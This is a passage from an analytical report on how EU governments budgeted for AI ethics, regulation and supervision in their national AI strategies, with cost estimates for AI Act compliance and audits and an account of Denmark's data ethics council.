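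These mistakes make the study a poor basis for comparing countries, but they barely weaken its finding on ethics. In these entries, the researchers included money they should have excluded, so they are unlikely to have missed a budget for an ethics committee by applying their rules too strictly.

### What DKK 60 million comes to

Denmark is a useful case because its government stated a total that includes ethics. The strategy contains 24 initiatives, for which the government earmarked DKK 60 million from 2019 to 2027. Spread evenly over the 24 initiatives and nine years, that is:

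60,000,000 ÷ 24 ÷ 9 ≈ 278,000

So each initiative would have had about DKK 280,000 a year, or roughly €37,000, which is probably too little to employ one official full time. The strategy converts the total to €9.2 million, but the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Fact sheet on the Danish National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* gives €8 million, which fits the exchange rate used in most other parts of the strategy.

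Seven of the 24 initiatives are in the strategy's chapter on a "responsible foundation" for AI. They include the Data Ethics Council, guidelines on the transparent use of algorithms by public authorities, and a package for businesses with a toolbox, a data-ethics label and a reporting duty for the largest companies. If each initiative had received the average amount, the seven together would have had just under DKK 2 million a year.

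Individual items may have cost more or less than the average. The government had already written its six ethical principles, and a reporting duty mostly takes officials' time, so the council could have received much more than an even share. But the total budget limited how much more. Ten times the average would have given the council DKK 25 million over the nine years, over 40% of the money for the whole strategy.

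The other initiatives may also have had less than the average. One of them, the investment pool for AI companies, had DKK 20 million over four years, and the strategy doesn't make clear whether this came out of the DKK 60 million. If it did, the remaining 23 initiatives had an average of about DKK 190,000 a year.

Foffano and colleagues entered the DKK 60 million under "national fund", as they had done with the Flemish total. Their finding for Denmark therefore means only that the government gave no separate figure for its ethics council or its label, although it did state a sum that covered both. The DKK 60 million for everything else is modest compared with the DKK 295 million for research on digital technologies and the planned DKK 410 million for digital welfare, both mentioned on the same page of the strategy.

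### Advice in place of government plans

Two of the 15 "official" strategies were advice to governments. The French text is a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament whom the prime minister had asked to lead a six-month mission on AI. The only French sum in the study comes from this report. It is a general budget of €15 billion for vocational training, primarily for low-skilled jobseekers and young people, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about what the French government meant to spend on AI, let alone on ethics.

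France is not among the five countries with plans for an ethics committee, although Villani (2018) recommended one in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*. The committee would cover digital technology and AI, be independent and have a basis in law. The chapter on the subject, available as AI for Humanity's *Specific Governance of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes modelling it on the French ethics committee for health and life sciences, which dates from 1983. The new committee would coordinate public debate and advise the state on its own use of AI, for example in surveillance. Villani also suggested a group of certified public experts who could audit algorithms and databases during legal proceedings or investigations by an independent authority. He does not give a sum for either proposal where he describes it.

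The study may have left out France because Villani could only recommend a committee, not promise one, but by that reasoning it should have left out Belgium too. AI4Belgium, a coalition, wrote the Belgian text, whose forty authors included AI practitioners, academics and government representatives. The European Commission's *Country report* on Belgium describes the text as a first step towards an official strategy. The €80 million a year that the study lists as a future Belgian investment was the minimum the coalition recommended.

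Lithuania is also missing from the five. In a summary of the Lithuanian strategy, AI Watch reports that an ethics committee would review AI's impact on fundamental rights. The only Lithuanian sum that Foffano and colleagues found was for academic research.

The list of five countries should therefore have included at least seven. If only government plans count, the corrected list still has five, with Lithuania replacing Belgium. The researchers probably missed some countries because they searched carefully for sums of money but describe no procedure for finding plans that don't state one. Adding the missing countries slightly widens the gap between promises and stated budgets, since neither country's plan gives a figure.

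### Does a missing figure mean missing money?

One objection to the study is that strategies are not budgets. For example, according to *Spain*, a Eurasia Review news item on the presentation of Spain's 2019 strategy, the strategy set priorities for research and innovation that a later state research plan would specify. It was therefore probably the wrong place to look for the cost of an ethics committee.

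A ministry can also pay for a small committee from its ordinary funds. Foffano and colleagues partly accept this, noting that some of the proposals build on existing initiatives and funding schemes. In the workshop paper, they also acknowledge that some states may have chosen not to present estimates.

Or the government may not have known yet what it wanted to set up. In April 2021, two years after Luxembourg's strategy, Prime Minister Xavier Bettel said that officials were still discussing an ethics committee, according to the news outlet Delano. The committee could have been a new body or a new division of the existing national ethics commission. These options would presumably have cost different amounts, so a figure in 2019 would have been a guess.

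These explanations leave open why the same governments gave figures for other things. Malta's is the clearest case. Its strategy promised €1 million a year to raise the country's profile through marketing and technology summits, but the researchers found no amount for the certification programme. The Danish government gave a figure for its pool for AI companies but not for its ethics council.

Part of the pattern is probably explained by the fact that many of the sums belong to programmes that already existed. Malta's research fund, for instance, had an annual budget of €2.2 million that officials could simply copy, while a new committee has no existing budget. But the Danish pool was also new, and the strategy gave its budget in detail, including the share that private investors had to contribute. Most likely, several governments decided they wanted an ethics body before they had worked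 out what it would do or cost, and had planned their support for companies more thoroughly.

The study can't establish that money was missing. Foffano and colleagues used stated sums to focus on concrete actions, but they acknowledge that their results may not reflect actual investment in the EU. They propose a follow-up on what became of the planned spending. They also concede that the amount of socially useful investment doesn't predict how effective the measures will be.

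In terms of the four stages, the committees and the Maltese programme were announced, but the strategies provide no evidence that anyone had budgeted for them individually. Without these figures, nobody can check later funding against the strategies. If the Danish council had received DKK 1 million in its second year, for example, neither parliament nor an auditor could have used the strategy to tell whether that was more or less than the government had promised.

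## Money for ethics and law in strategies revised since 2020

In 2019, Spain's government planned an ethics committee but did not state a budget for it, and neither did the other governments with such plans in the study by Foffano and colleagues. In 2021, Spain budgeted small sums for a national AI seal and an observatory to follow the technology's effects. Its new strategy in 2024 gave no figure for the body that was to supervise AI. Germany's government raised its planned AI spending from €3 billion to €5 billion and named supercomputers, data and research centres as the main uses of the extra money.

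### Spain's €6.6 million

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented Spain's strategy in December 2020 with €600 million of public investment for 2021–2023, according to his office's news item *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (La Moncloa, 2020). Values and rights were one of the strategy's six fields of action. In June 2021, the government published detailed costs for much of the strategy in *Componente 16 Estrategia nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Gobierno de España, 2021), part of Spain's plan for using the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. These costs came to €500 million, all of which the fund was to pay.

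| Purpose | € million, 2021–2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in companies | 213.0 | 42.6% |
| Research and innovation | 190.0 | 38.0% |
| Data and computing platforms | 50.0 | 10.0% |
| Talent | 37.4 | 7.5% |
| Ethical and regulatory framework | 6.6 | 1.3% |
| Management costs | 3.0 | 0.6% |

The money for ethics and regulation covers four measures: €1.1 million for a plan to protect vulnerable groups, €0.8 million for public awareness and trust, €2.1 million for the observatory and €2.6 million for the seal. The share is therefore:

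1.1 + 0.8 + 2.1 + 2.6 = 6.6

6.6 ÷ 500 = 0.0132, or 1.32%

A broader count could include the €5 million for "green algorithms" that use less energy, since the EU's experts listed environmental well-being among their seven requirements. That would bring the total to €11.6 million, or 2.3%, about the same share as Flanders gave to the ethical, legal and societal side of its AI plan.

A low share of funding for ethics is only weak evidence of low priority. Grants to hundreds of companies cost more than writing the criteria for a seal, and if the government had bought another supercomputer, the share for ethics would have fallen even with the same ethics measures. What officials expected to get for the money is more informative.

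Most items were priced by comparison with earlier public contracts. A study of the risks of AI to vulnerable groups was priced at about six times a €106,000 contract on privacy in connected devices, because the new study would cover more kinds of risk and more areas of life. Manuals of good practice were priced at 50% more than manuals on digital transformation in tourism.

These comparisons are rough, but they show how modest some of the plans were. The observatory was to have €587,500 for two years of regular studies, €175,000 to assess the legal and ethical effects of automation in public administration, and €165,000 to build a web portal. It would also run a public mailbox, where specialists in AI and law would examine requests and complaints from citizens and companies. The mailbox had a budget of €30,000 for the whole contract, which would have paid for perhaps a few hours of specialist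 work a week if the contract ran for two years.

The cost table had no line for some measures, perhaps because the ministry could cover them from its ordinary budget. These included the legislation needed for regulatory sandboxes and a council to advise the ministry on AI policy.

### Recovery money and its end date

The recovery fund could pay for Spanish measures only until 2026. Universities that wanted money for a chair in AI had to show how they would keep the chair going afterwards, and the government promised its research network further public funding once the EU money ended. The passages that introduce the observatory and the seal include no such arrangements.

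This matters more for a seal than for a study or a handbook, which are finished once written. The Spanish plan included technical standards for the seal, a framework for accrediting the companies that would award it, and a mechanism for monitoring it continuously. This work has to continue for as long as companies use the seal. The government intended to buy all of its ethics measures through public contracts, and the cost table shows no permanent posts for them.

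The fund's purpose probably also affected what the government asked for. Officials justified the €500 million by its effects on growth and jobs, and expected every public euro to attract three more from private investors. Grants for companies fit that reasoning much better than an ethics observatory does. The pattern extended beyond Spain. Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues expected countries to use their recovery plans for basic AI research and for using AI in online government, education and smaller companies.

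### Fewer measures in 2023, no sum for the supervisor in 2024

By May 2023, the government had changed the list. *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Gobierno de España, 2023) gives only one sum under ethics and regulation, €4.3 million for both the seal and a sandbox for testing the draft AI Act. Officials had already committed this money by awarding the contracts.

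The amounts in the report's budget table add up to €644 million, including some from other parts of the recovery plan. The €4.3 million is 0.67% of that, about half the 2021 share. The government had also put €1.4 million into a university chair on AI and democracy, which it listed under talent. Including that money raises the share to 0.9%.

The observatory is missing from the 2023 progress report, although Gobierno de España (2023) still named it in an addendum to the recovery plan that October. The plan for vulnerable groups appears only in a paragraph on social effects, with no amount given. The government may have paid for both another way, but the two documents don't show what happened to about €3 million of planned spending.

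A new strategy followed in May 2024. According to a government press release (Gobierno de España, 2024), it had €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025, on top of €600 million already committed, and most of the money again came from the recovery plan. The strategy, *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (Gobierno de España, 2024), groups its measures under eight "levers", the last of which concerns AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI.

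The agency was to become a "Think & Do Tank", supervise the responsible and innovative use of AI, and serve as an international point of reference. The strategy's table of milestones and funds lists no sum for these three tasks and only one milestone, "AESIA operativa" (AESIA operational), due by the end of 2024.

The table also gives no sum for sustainable data centres, so the blank for AESIA doesn't necessarily mean that the government neglected the agency. The €1.5 billion announced probably doesn't include money for AESIA, since the sums for the other measures already come to about €1.6 billion. They exceed the announced total partly because some of them are upper limits. AESIA's running costs presumably had to come from the ordinary state budget.

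In his foreword, the minister for digital transformation, José Luis Escrivá, rejects the idea that AI is an outside force that people must "humanise" by adding ethical components. He describes technology, society and law as developing together, which would explain the missing budget line for ethics. Malta's 2025 draft strategy is similar, with ethical principles underlying every measure. This approach has some merit, since a separate ethics office can easily become a place where other departments send their problems, but it leaves parliament without a figure for ethics spending to check.

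### Germany's rise from €3 billion to €5 billion

Germany's governing coalition decided on the increase in June 2020, as part of a national stimulus package during the pandemic. The German Federal Government (2020) then updated its strategy in December. The new total covered the period up to 2025, and the additional €2 billion was "in particular" for four purposes:

- modernising and adding supercomputers
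- making previously inaccessible data available
- strengthening AI research centres and linking them to regional businesses
- building networks of companies and researchers with international appeal

Ethics, standards and supervision aren't on this list, although the "regulatory framework" is one of the strategy's five priorities. The government wanted to develop Germany's existing quality infrastructure into "a system for safe, secure and trustworthy AI". It had also set up an observatory for AI in work and society, which was developing indicators of how employers and others use AI.

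The words "in particular" allow for other spending, so it would be wrong to record Germany's spending on ethics and law as zero. Even 1% of the total would be €50 million, more than seven times the Spanish sum for ethics and regulation. That could pay for a good deal of supervision without being noticeable in the headline figure.

The total may not have been firm. When the government published the update, it was still drafting a plan for distributing the extra €2 billion. It added that any further needs would require "direct, complete and permanent counter-financing", meaning that ministries would have to find the money elsewhere permanently. A new body with permanent staff would have found this condition especially hard to meet.

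In a Bundestag document, members of the German parliament asked how the government would use and finance the €2.5 billion still missing for 2022 to 2025, and how it would divide the money among the ministries. Much of the German total was therefore a political commitment that still needed funding in later budgets.

### Research, certificates and supervision

Funding totals for "trustworthy AI" can combine money for research, for advice or certification, and for supervision. Only a supervisor can force an unwilling company to comply, so the table separates these purposes as far as the stated figures allow.

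| Plan | Period | Total | Research and public information | Advice and certification | Supervision | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2021 | 2021–2023 | €500m | €1.9m | €4.7m | No sum | 1.3% |
| Spain, 2023 | From 2021 | €644m | €1.4m | €4.3m, including the sandbox | No sum for the agency | 0.9% |
| Spain, 2024 | 2024–2025 | €1,500m | €1.5m | No sum | No sum | 0.1% |
| Germany, 2020 | Up to 2025 | €5,000m | No separate figure in the total | No separate figure in the total | No separate figure in the total | Unknown |

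The €1.5 million for Spain in 2024 is for a public platform to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots. Counting it as money for ethics and law is generous, because developers may use the platform only to find out which model writes better Spanish. The sandbox is also hard to classify, because it helps companies prepare for the law and gives officials practice in applying it but isn't enforcement.

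Spain's stated funding for ethics went mainly to studies, advice and voluntary certification. That made sense in 2021, when there was no AI law to enforce. By 2024 the government had centred its plans for responsible AI on supervision, but the strategy gave no figure for it.

### More weight on computing and adoption

Only four countries had updated their first strategy by February 2022, according to Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues. By 2025, most major economies worldwide had done so or were working on it. Faveri and Bhasin observe that these second-generation plans give more weight to access to computing power, data under national control, and talent. The plans also mention safety frameworks, so governments are still addressing trust as well as growth.

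Spain changed course on computing between 2021 and 2024. In 2021, the government ruled out paying for more supercomputers, apart from a €22 million project in quantum computing, and wanted to give companies better access to the existing ones. The first measure in the 2024 strategy was to increase the capacity of MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, with €55–90 million. The government also committed to ALIA, a family of language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages.

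The Spanish government said that computing capacity had grown sharply since 2020 and that large general-purpose models had appeared. Demand for AI was rising, and the government wanted to keep shortages of computers, data or trained people from slowing the spread of AI. It saw ALIA as infrastructure on which Spanish companies could build their own products.

Most of the new money, however, was for adoption. The strategy sets aside up to €650 million to help smaller companies with digital tools and advice, and €400 million for a fund that invests in technology companies. Together, these make up about two thirds of the sums in the table of milestones, compared with 43% for the use of AI in companies in 2021. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2021 cost table left out the investment fund, but the shift towards adoption is fairly clear. The government argued that smaller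 firms needed the most help.

The German government had given similar reasons in 2020. It wanted the country to be competitive during and after the pandemic, and worried that AI research was growing very quickly elsewhere. Only about 6% of the companies in one survey used AI, and firms had failed to fill 43% of their AI vacancies in 2019. These are reasonable grounds for spending on research, training and adoption. But spending a few million euros on a certification scheme would hardly have delayed work on a supercomputer, so they don't explain why a government would not state the cost of its ethical measures.

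### Did the AI Act make national measures unnecessary?

A government could defend small or missing sums by saying that the coming AI Act would make national schemes redundant, and Spain's seal for trustworthy AI partly supports this. In 2021, the Spanish government planned the seal for AI products and services in general and promised to make it compatible with the coming EU rules. In 2023, it offered the seal only for systems outside the Act's high-risk requirements, where it would not duplicate them. It also paired the seal with a sandbox for testing those requirements, so some of the national ethics money was helping companies prepare for the European law.

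The Spanish government still saw a purpose for a seal. In its progress report, it argued that AI's effects on society call for ethical criteria in every use, including those the Act largely leaves unregulated. Its 2024 strategy gave AESIA the similar task of helping makers of lower-risk systems demonstrate quality, transparency and safety. In that strategy, the government also wrote that adopting rules was not enough to make the economy and society benefit from AI.

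Timing is also a difficulty, because Germany's coalition chose its spending priorities in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The coalition knew from the White Paper that binding rules were likely, but not what they would contain or which national measures they would replace.

The argument is strongest for certificates covering high-risk systems, since a voluntary check adds little to a compulsory one. It is weak for advisory bodies, which the Act doesn't replace, and it fails for supervision, because the Act gives national governments more work. A state that drops its own ethics programme because of the Act still has to pay people who can inspect AI systems, even if that money is listed in an agency's budget instead of the AI strategy.

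## What an ethical and legal framework costs to run

Supervising AI is an ongoing expense because most of the money pays for specialists' time and the systems they check keep changing. A government can buy a case database once, but it has to pay caseworkers every year. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that public agencies need staff who can test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to retire it. They add that funding must continue after a government announces its strategy.

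### One-off and recurring costs

| Part of the framework | Paid once | Recurs | Renewed as AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Recruitment, first training | Salaries | Training on new kinds of model |
| Audits | Procedures and templates | Staff time for each audit | Repeat audits of altered systems |
| Methods and standards | First version | Test data, committee work | New versions |
| Test facilities and sandboxes | Equipment, legal basis | Staff, electricity, licences | Hardware and testing tools |
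| Complaint handling | Online form, case database | Staff who answer and investigate | Guidance on new kinds of case |

Salaries are probably the largest cost, and a supervisor needs more than one kind of expert. If a hospital's AI tool misses more strokes in women than in men, an engineer can measure the difference, a doctor can judge how dangerous it is, and a lawyer can say whether it breaks the law. Small countries can save money by borrowing specialists from other authorities, but those specialists then have less time for their usual work.

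Assessment methods need continuing research as well as people to apply them. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) finds that current approaches are often theoretical or limited to one field, and that few researchers have tested them across different kinds of organisation. The AI Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, so they must keep updating assessments made before the sale.

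The cost of testing is hard to predict. The most detailed figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. For comparison, they looked at products that EU law already regulated and found that testing gardening equipment could cost from €100 to €1 million, depending largely on whether a company already owned a laboratory.

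Publicly funded test facilities can spare small companies this expense, but taxpayers pay for it instead. The Commission expected these facilities and regulatory sandboxes to help small companies, but wrote in 2021 that it could not accurately determine the value of this support. Spain's €4.3 million covers both its seal and its sandbox, so it gives only a rough upper limit for the cost of one sandbox. Sandboxes also require officials to agree a plan with each company and supervise the trial. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, data protection authorities must take part when a trial involves personal data, which adds to staff costs.

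A supervisor has little control over how many complaints it receives. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also ask it for a company's documents, and it has to respond without undue delay. A fixed sum for complaints, such as the €30,000 for Spain's planned mailbox, therefore pays for a certain number of hours of work but doesn't ensure that somebody looks into every case.

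### An audit of software that ranks job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a market surveillance authority audits a program that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act classes as a high-risk use. The provider assesses for itself whether the program complies with the Act, so the authority's auditors may be the first outsiders to examine it.

A lawyer and a software engineer begin with the documents, including the instructions for employers. They check what the provider says the program is for, which risks it identified, and whether the version on sale is the one it described. If the provider tested the program on applications for office jobs but sells it to hospitals, they already have a problem to follow up.

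A data scientist then examines the training data with a recruitment specialist. A program trained on a company's past hiring decisions may have learned the preferences of the managers who made them. The specialist can tell whether "good applicant" in the data means someone who did the job well or just someone who got an interview.

To test accuracy, a machine-learning engineer runs the program on applications the provider did not use in training and compares its ranking with the judgement of experienced recruiters. The engineer also changes small details that shouldn't matter, such as the file format, and checks whether applicants move up or down.

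The bias test needs a statistician and a lawyer who specialises in discrimination. In an invented example, 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications apply, and the program shortlists 100 of the men (20%) and 60 of the women (12%). The statistician checks whether chance or a relevant difference, such as a required licence, could explain the gap. The lawyer then decides whether the law permits the criterion that causes it.

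A test for ethnic bias is harder because it may need sensitive personal data. The AI Act lets providers use such data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data afterwards, and this permission does not let them share it. A data protection lawyer therefore has to settle how the authority's team can check the result.

A work psychologist assesses human oversight by watching recruiters use the program. If recruiters see only the top 50 names, they can't notice a good applicant in 300th place. The psychologist also checks how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether they have time to do so.

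The team then writes a report that the provider can respond to and a court can understand. If the provider retrains the program to remove the bias, the engineers have to repeat the accuracy tests too, because the retraining may have changed other parts of the ranking.

The European Commission's supporting study estimates how long a notified body would need for similar work on an average system. The specialists in the table are those from the example above.

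| Part of the audit | Main specialists | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Records and information for users | Lawyer, software engineer | 10 |
| Training data | Data scientist, recruitment specialist | 14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Machine-learning engineer, statistician | 19 |
| Human oversight | Work psychologist | 6 |
| Report, the provider's reply, follow-up | Lawyer with the whole team | No separate estimate |

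The total of 49 hours is about a week and a half of one person's work. A manager with regulatory experience told the researchers that a more complex system could easily take two or three times as long. The estimate also assumes that the applicant wants a certificate and so has a reason to cooperate. A company under investigation may send documents late or dispute every finding.

### What compliance costs a company

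The researchers based their estimates on a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five legal requirements would create, estimated how many minutes each would take, and applied an hourly wage of €32. The tasks came to 343 hours, or about €11,000. Data, security tests and a fifth of a full-time post raised the total to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

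The Commission used the same study to reach a much lower figure. Its impact assessment put the cost for suppliers at around €10,000 per system, falling to €6,000–7,000 by 2025 as they made compliance part of their normal work. The Commission left out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because companies have to make sure their products work anyway, and €7,764 for human oversight, which it treated as a cost to users. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, point out that the Commission excluded some cost categories, and advise readers to treat its assessment and the supporting study as separate sources.

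The Commission's reasoning is fair for basic accuracy tests, but the study also includes hiring outsiders to attack the product, and a company can sell a working product without doing that. Oversight also costs money when the customer pays for it, and a public employment service would pay with public money.

The two documents also differ on whether the cost recurs. The researchers call the €29,277 annual, whereas the Commission treats its own figure as a fixed cost for each system a company develops.

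A check by a notified body costs extra. The researchers estimated €23,000 for one system, made up of €18,200 in fees and €4,800 for the company's paperwork. A basic French certificate for IT security costs a similar amount, at €25,000–35,000. But experts from the medical device industry told the researchers that notified bodies there did not offer this kind of examination for software, because of the time, the cost and a lack of expertise. Companies instead had their quality management systems certified, which are the procedures they use to control how they develop, test and change their products.

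| Company with 100 employees and one AI product | One-off cost | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No quality management system yet | €193,000–330,050 | €71,400 |
| Upgrades an existing system | €117,750–174,800 | €71,400 |

For a company starting from nothing, the running costs add up to more than the one-off cost within about three to five years. They consist of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for an employee to maintain the system. The researchers probably overstated these costs for the company that upgrades, because they include the employee's full cost even though they describe the maintenance as part of the company's normal business.

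These figures come mainly from two interviews with one expert in health software at Philips. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey considered them the most realistic estimates, which is limited support. They may be too high for small companies today, since the 2026 amendments extended simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

### Disputed assumptions

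Most of the experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. They also declined to endorse the study's figure of €10,000 for testing, because there were no common procedures for testing AI and companies might face high costs in the first years. Both objections suggest that the estimates are too low.

The researchers' allowance for work that companies would have done anyway is even less certain. They assumed that industries that use more data were better prepared for the law. By that measure, hotels and restaurants were better prepared than health care, although makers of medical devices already had to get their products certified.

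The estimated total for the EU depends heavily on such assumptions. Under the higher forecast for the AI market, the study's estimate for 2025 is €11.4 billion if the law covers every AI system. Excluding work that companies would do anyway reduces it to €7.3 billion. Counting only high-risk systems, assumed to be a tenth of the total, reduces it further to €726 million. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study's figures in a paper that led to headlines about a cost of $36 billion. CEPS (2021) published a reply.

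*The AI Act* (2022), by the consultancy Intellera, criticises the method of scaling up compliance costs, which assumes that they rise in proportion to the value of the AI market and does not distinguish between companies that provide AI and companies that use it. Intellera instead modelled a provider with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. Its objection is sound, and the supporting study itself contains evidence for it. A company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay about €216,000–319,000 in the first year, roughly 80% of the cost for a company twice its size.

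Later official documents indicate more clearly whether costs will rise or fall than by how much. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it warned that delays in standards and in setting up authorities and assessment bodies could significantly raise costs for businesses and public authorities, according to a summary on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments.

### How many people does a supervisor need?

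Companies pay for their own assessments and for the fees of notified bodies, so those costs needn't appear in a national AI budget. The state pays for supervision. In 2021, the Commission expected each member state to need the equivalent of one to 25 full-time staff for this, depending on the authorities it already had. At the study's figure of €62,400 a year per full-time employee, their pay would come to at most €1.56 million a year.

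The Commission did not base this range on a number of systems or inspections. For comparison, it mentioned that data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones. One person may be enough to coordinate inspectors who already work for other authorities, but could not carry out the audit described above.

At EU level, the Commission expected to need ten people to support a coordinating board. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff by July 2026. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), an article on a Czech website for AI companies. The Commission's estimate went out of date when legislators gave the EU the job of supervising general-purpose models, so the later figures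 don't show how accurate it was. AI Founders expects a staff of 36 to enforce the rules mostly in response to complaints.

The effect of staffing on the number of audits is easier to see in an illustrative example. An authority has ten auditors who each work 200 days a year, and an audit takes 40 working days in total:

10 × 200 ÷ 40 = 50 audits a year

The European Commission's study provides the €62,400 for each auditor. For overheads, the example uses the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. In 2018, about half of its €14.4 million budget was for its members and staff, so the example adds one euro of other costs for every euro of pay:

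10 × €62,400 × 2 = €1,248,000 a year

€1,248,000 ÷ 50 = €24,960 per audit

If each audit takes 80 days, the same team completes 25 audits a year at €49,920 each. To get back to 50 a year, the authority needs 20 auditors and about €2.5 million.

Both durations are assumptions. If reviewing and testing an average product takes seven days, as the manager suggested, ten auditors could check about 285 systems a year, but they would have no time to deal with a company's objections or test a corrected version.

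The cost of an audit depends as much on pay as on time. The study's hourly rate for an audit by a notified body was €300. An authority that couldn't recruit specialists and hired them at that rate would pay €90,000 for a 40-day audit, or €4.5 million for 50 such audits. It might still need a few permanent experts to judge whether the contractors had done the work properly.

Fees are another way to pay for supervision. The European Medicines Agency, which had 869 employees and a budget of €358.1 million in 2020, got about 86% of its money from fees and charges. An AI supervisor could charge companies for advice or approval, but it would be difficult to use fees to finance inspections that nobody had requested.

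### The first European standard

Standards affect the price of every audit, because without a standard method the auditors and the provider first have to agree on which test to use. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. It brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

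After missing their deadlines, the standards bodies took a shortcut, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If a draft receives enough support in a public enquiry, they publish it without the usual formal vote. They leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version, which the committee starts preparing immediately after publication. Companies may therefore have to adapt to a second version soon after the first.

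The quality management standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It helps a company organise its documents, responsibilities and controls, but an auditor also needs methods for testing the system itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything." Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come.

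The high-risk duties were postponed partly because standards were late. The Commission had wanted the duties to apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Companies can now plan, but the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again. Auditors would then have to work out more of their methods case by case, and audits would probably take longer.

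### The supply of notified bodies

Legislators also blamed delays in setting up the national systems for conformity assessment. A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI for which a state has approved it, so a laboratory that specialises in medical scanners can't assess face recognition without further approval. The 2026 amendments introduced a list of codes for these specialisms. They also allow a single application where product law provides for one, so that a laboratory doesn't have to seek approval twice.

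Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that states might not be able to start approving notified bodies under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to approve them and then assess the products. Team-NB expected bottlenecks and said missing standards would make each assessment more complex. Its members would benefit from simpler approval, but they are well placed to know how much work they can take on.

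The final amendments allow bodies already approved under certain product laws to assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. Any body that still lacks approval under the AI Act would then have to stop these assessments, at the time manufacturers are likely to need them most.

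## What became of the announced ethics committees

Foffano and colleagues counted five countries with plans for an ethics committee but no stated budget. Denmark, Spain and Belgium have since set up advisory bodies that roughly match those plans. Luxembourg got only as far as a panel of lawyers to judge project proposals, and Malta's committee is hard to trace. Only Denmark's council clearly has its own account in the state budget, and it also has the longest documented record of work. The Danish case, however, gives some reasons to doubt that money made the difference.

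### Denmark's council and its account

In October 2018, the Danish government announced a council to advise it on the responsible use of data by public authorities, Research Professional News reported. A temporary expert group, Ekspertgruppen om dataetik, had been working on data ethics since March. Its report, *Data i menneskets tjeneste* (2018), followed in November with nine recommendations, the first of which was to set up the council.

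The council has no law of its own. Its terms of reference, dated 30 January 2019 and archived by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, provided for 12 members with four-year terms, renewable once. The ministers for justice, business and innovation would each appoint three members, the justice minister would also appoint the chair, and a parliamentary committee would nominate the other two. Justitsministeriet's *Medlemmer af Dataetisk Råd* (2019) lists a manager from the telecoms company TDC and the director of the Danish Institute for Human Rights among the first members. The terms of reference set no budget, and the justice, finance and business ministries shared the secretariat.

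Under its terms, the council could advise parliament, ministers and authorities, and choose its own topics, but it could not judge individual cases or decide whether somebody had broken the law. That remained the job of the data protection authority.

On 1 January 2022, the Danish government opened a National Centre for Ethics and transferred the council to it by royal resolution, according to Nationalt Center for Etik. The centre also serves the committees that approve medical trials and Denmark's older Council on Ethics, which dates from 1987 and deals mainly with medicine and biotechnology.

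Nationalt Center for Etik's *Årsrapport 2025* shows a separate account for the data ethics council, which overspent by DKK 0.2 million on its projects, but doesn't give the size of the account. The whole centre received DKK 16.4 million (about €2.2 million) from the state in 2025. That money also had to pay for other bodies, so the council's share was probably modest.

Even so, the council's overspend alone was more than half of the DKK 280,000 a year that each initiative would have received if Denmark's AI strategy budget had been split evenly. The strategy's total budget was almost certainly a poor guide to what the council would cost.

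By 2025, the council had 16 members. It held four ordinary meetings, a retreat and a summer seminar, and commented on nine bills or groups of bills. It also completed four projects:

- a report on generative AI in public administration, with eight recommendations
- a report on AI in health and welfare, with four
- a report on checking people's age online, with six
- an assessment of facial recognition by the police, which found the technology defensible in only four narrow situations and recommended banning its most intrusive forms

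A presentation by the council (Dataetisk Råd in Danish) shows that facial recognition was already one of its projects in 2022, along with a practical guide to data ethics and teaching material for schools.

In January 2026, the centre moved into the budget of the Danish Health Authority, where it remains a separate unit. The council chose to work that year on AI in social services, digital sovereignty, and tools for health professionals and companies. The council thus still had a work programme seven years after its founding. It now belongs to a health agency, although much of its work concerns policing, schools and business.

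### Bills that bypassed the council

The annual report lists the council's publications but not what ministers did with them. Letters to parliament give some idea of the ministers' response, which is not encouraging.

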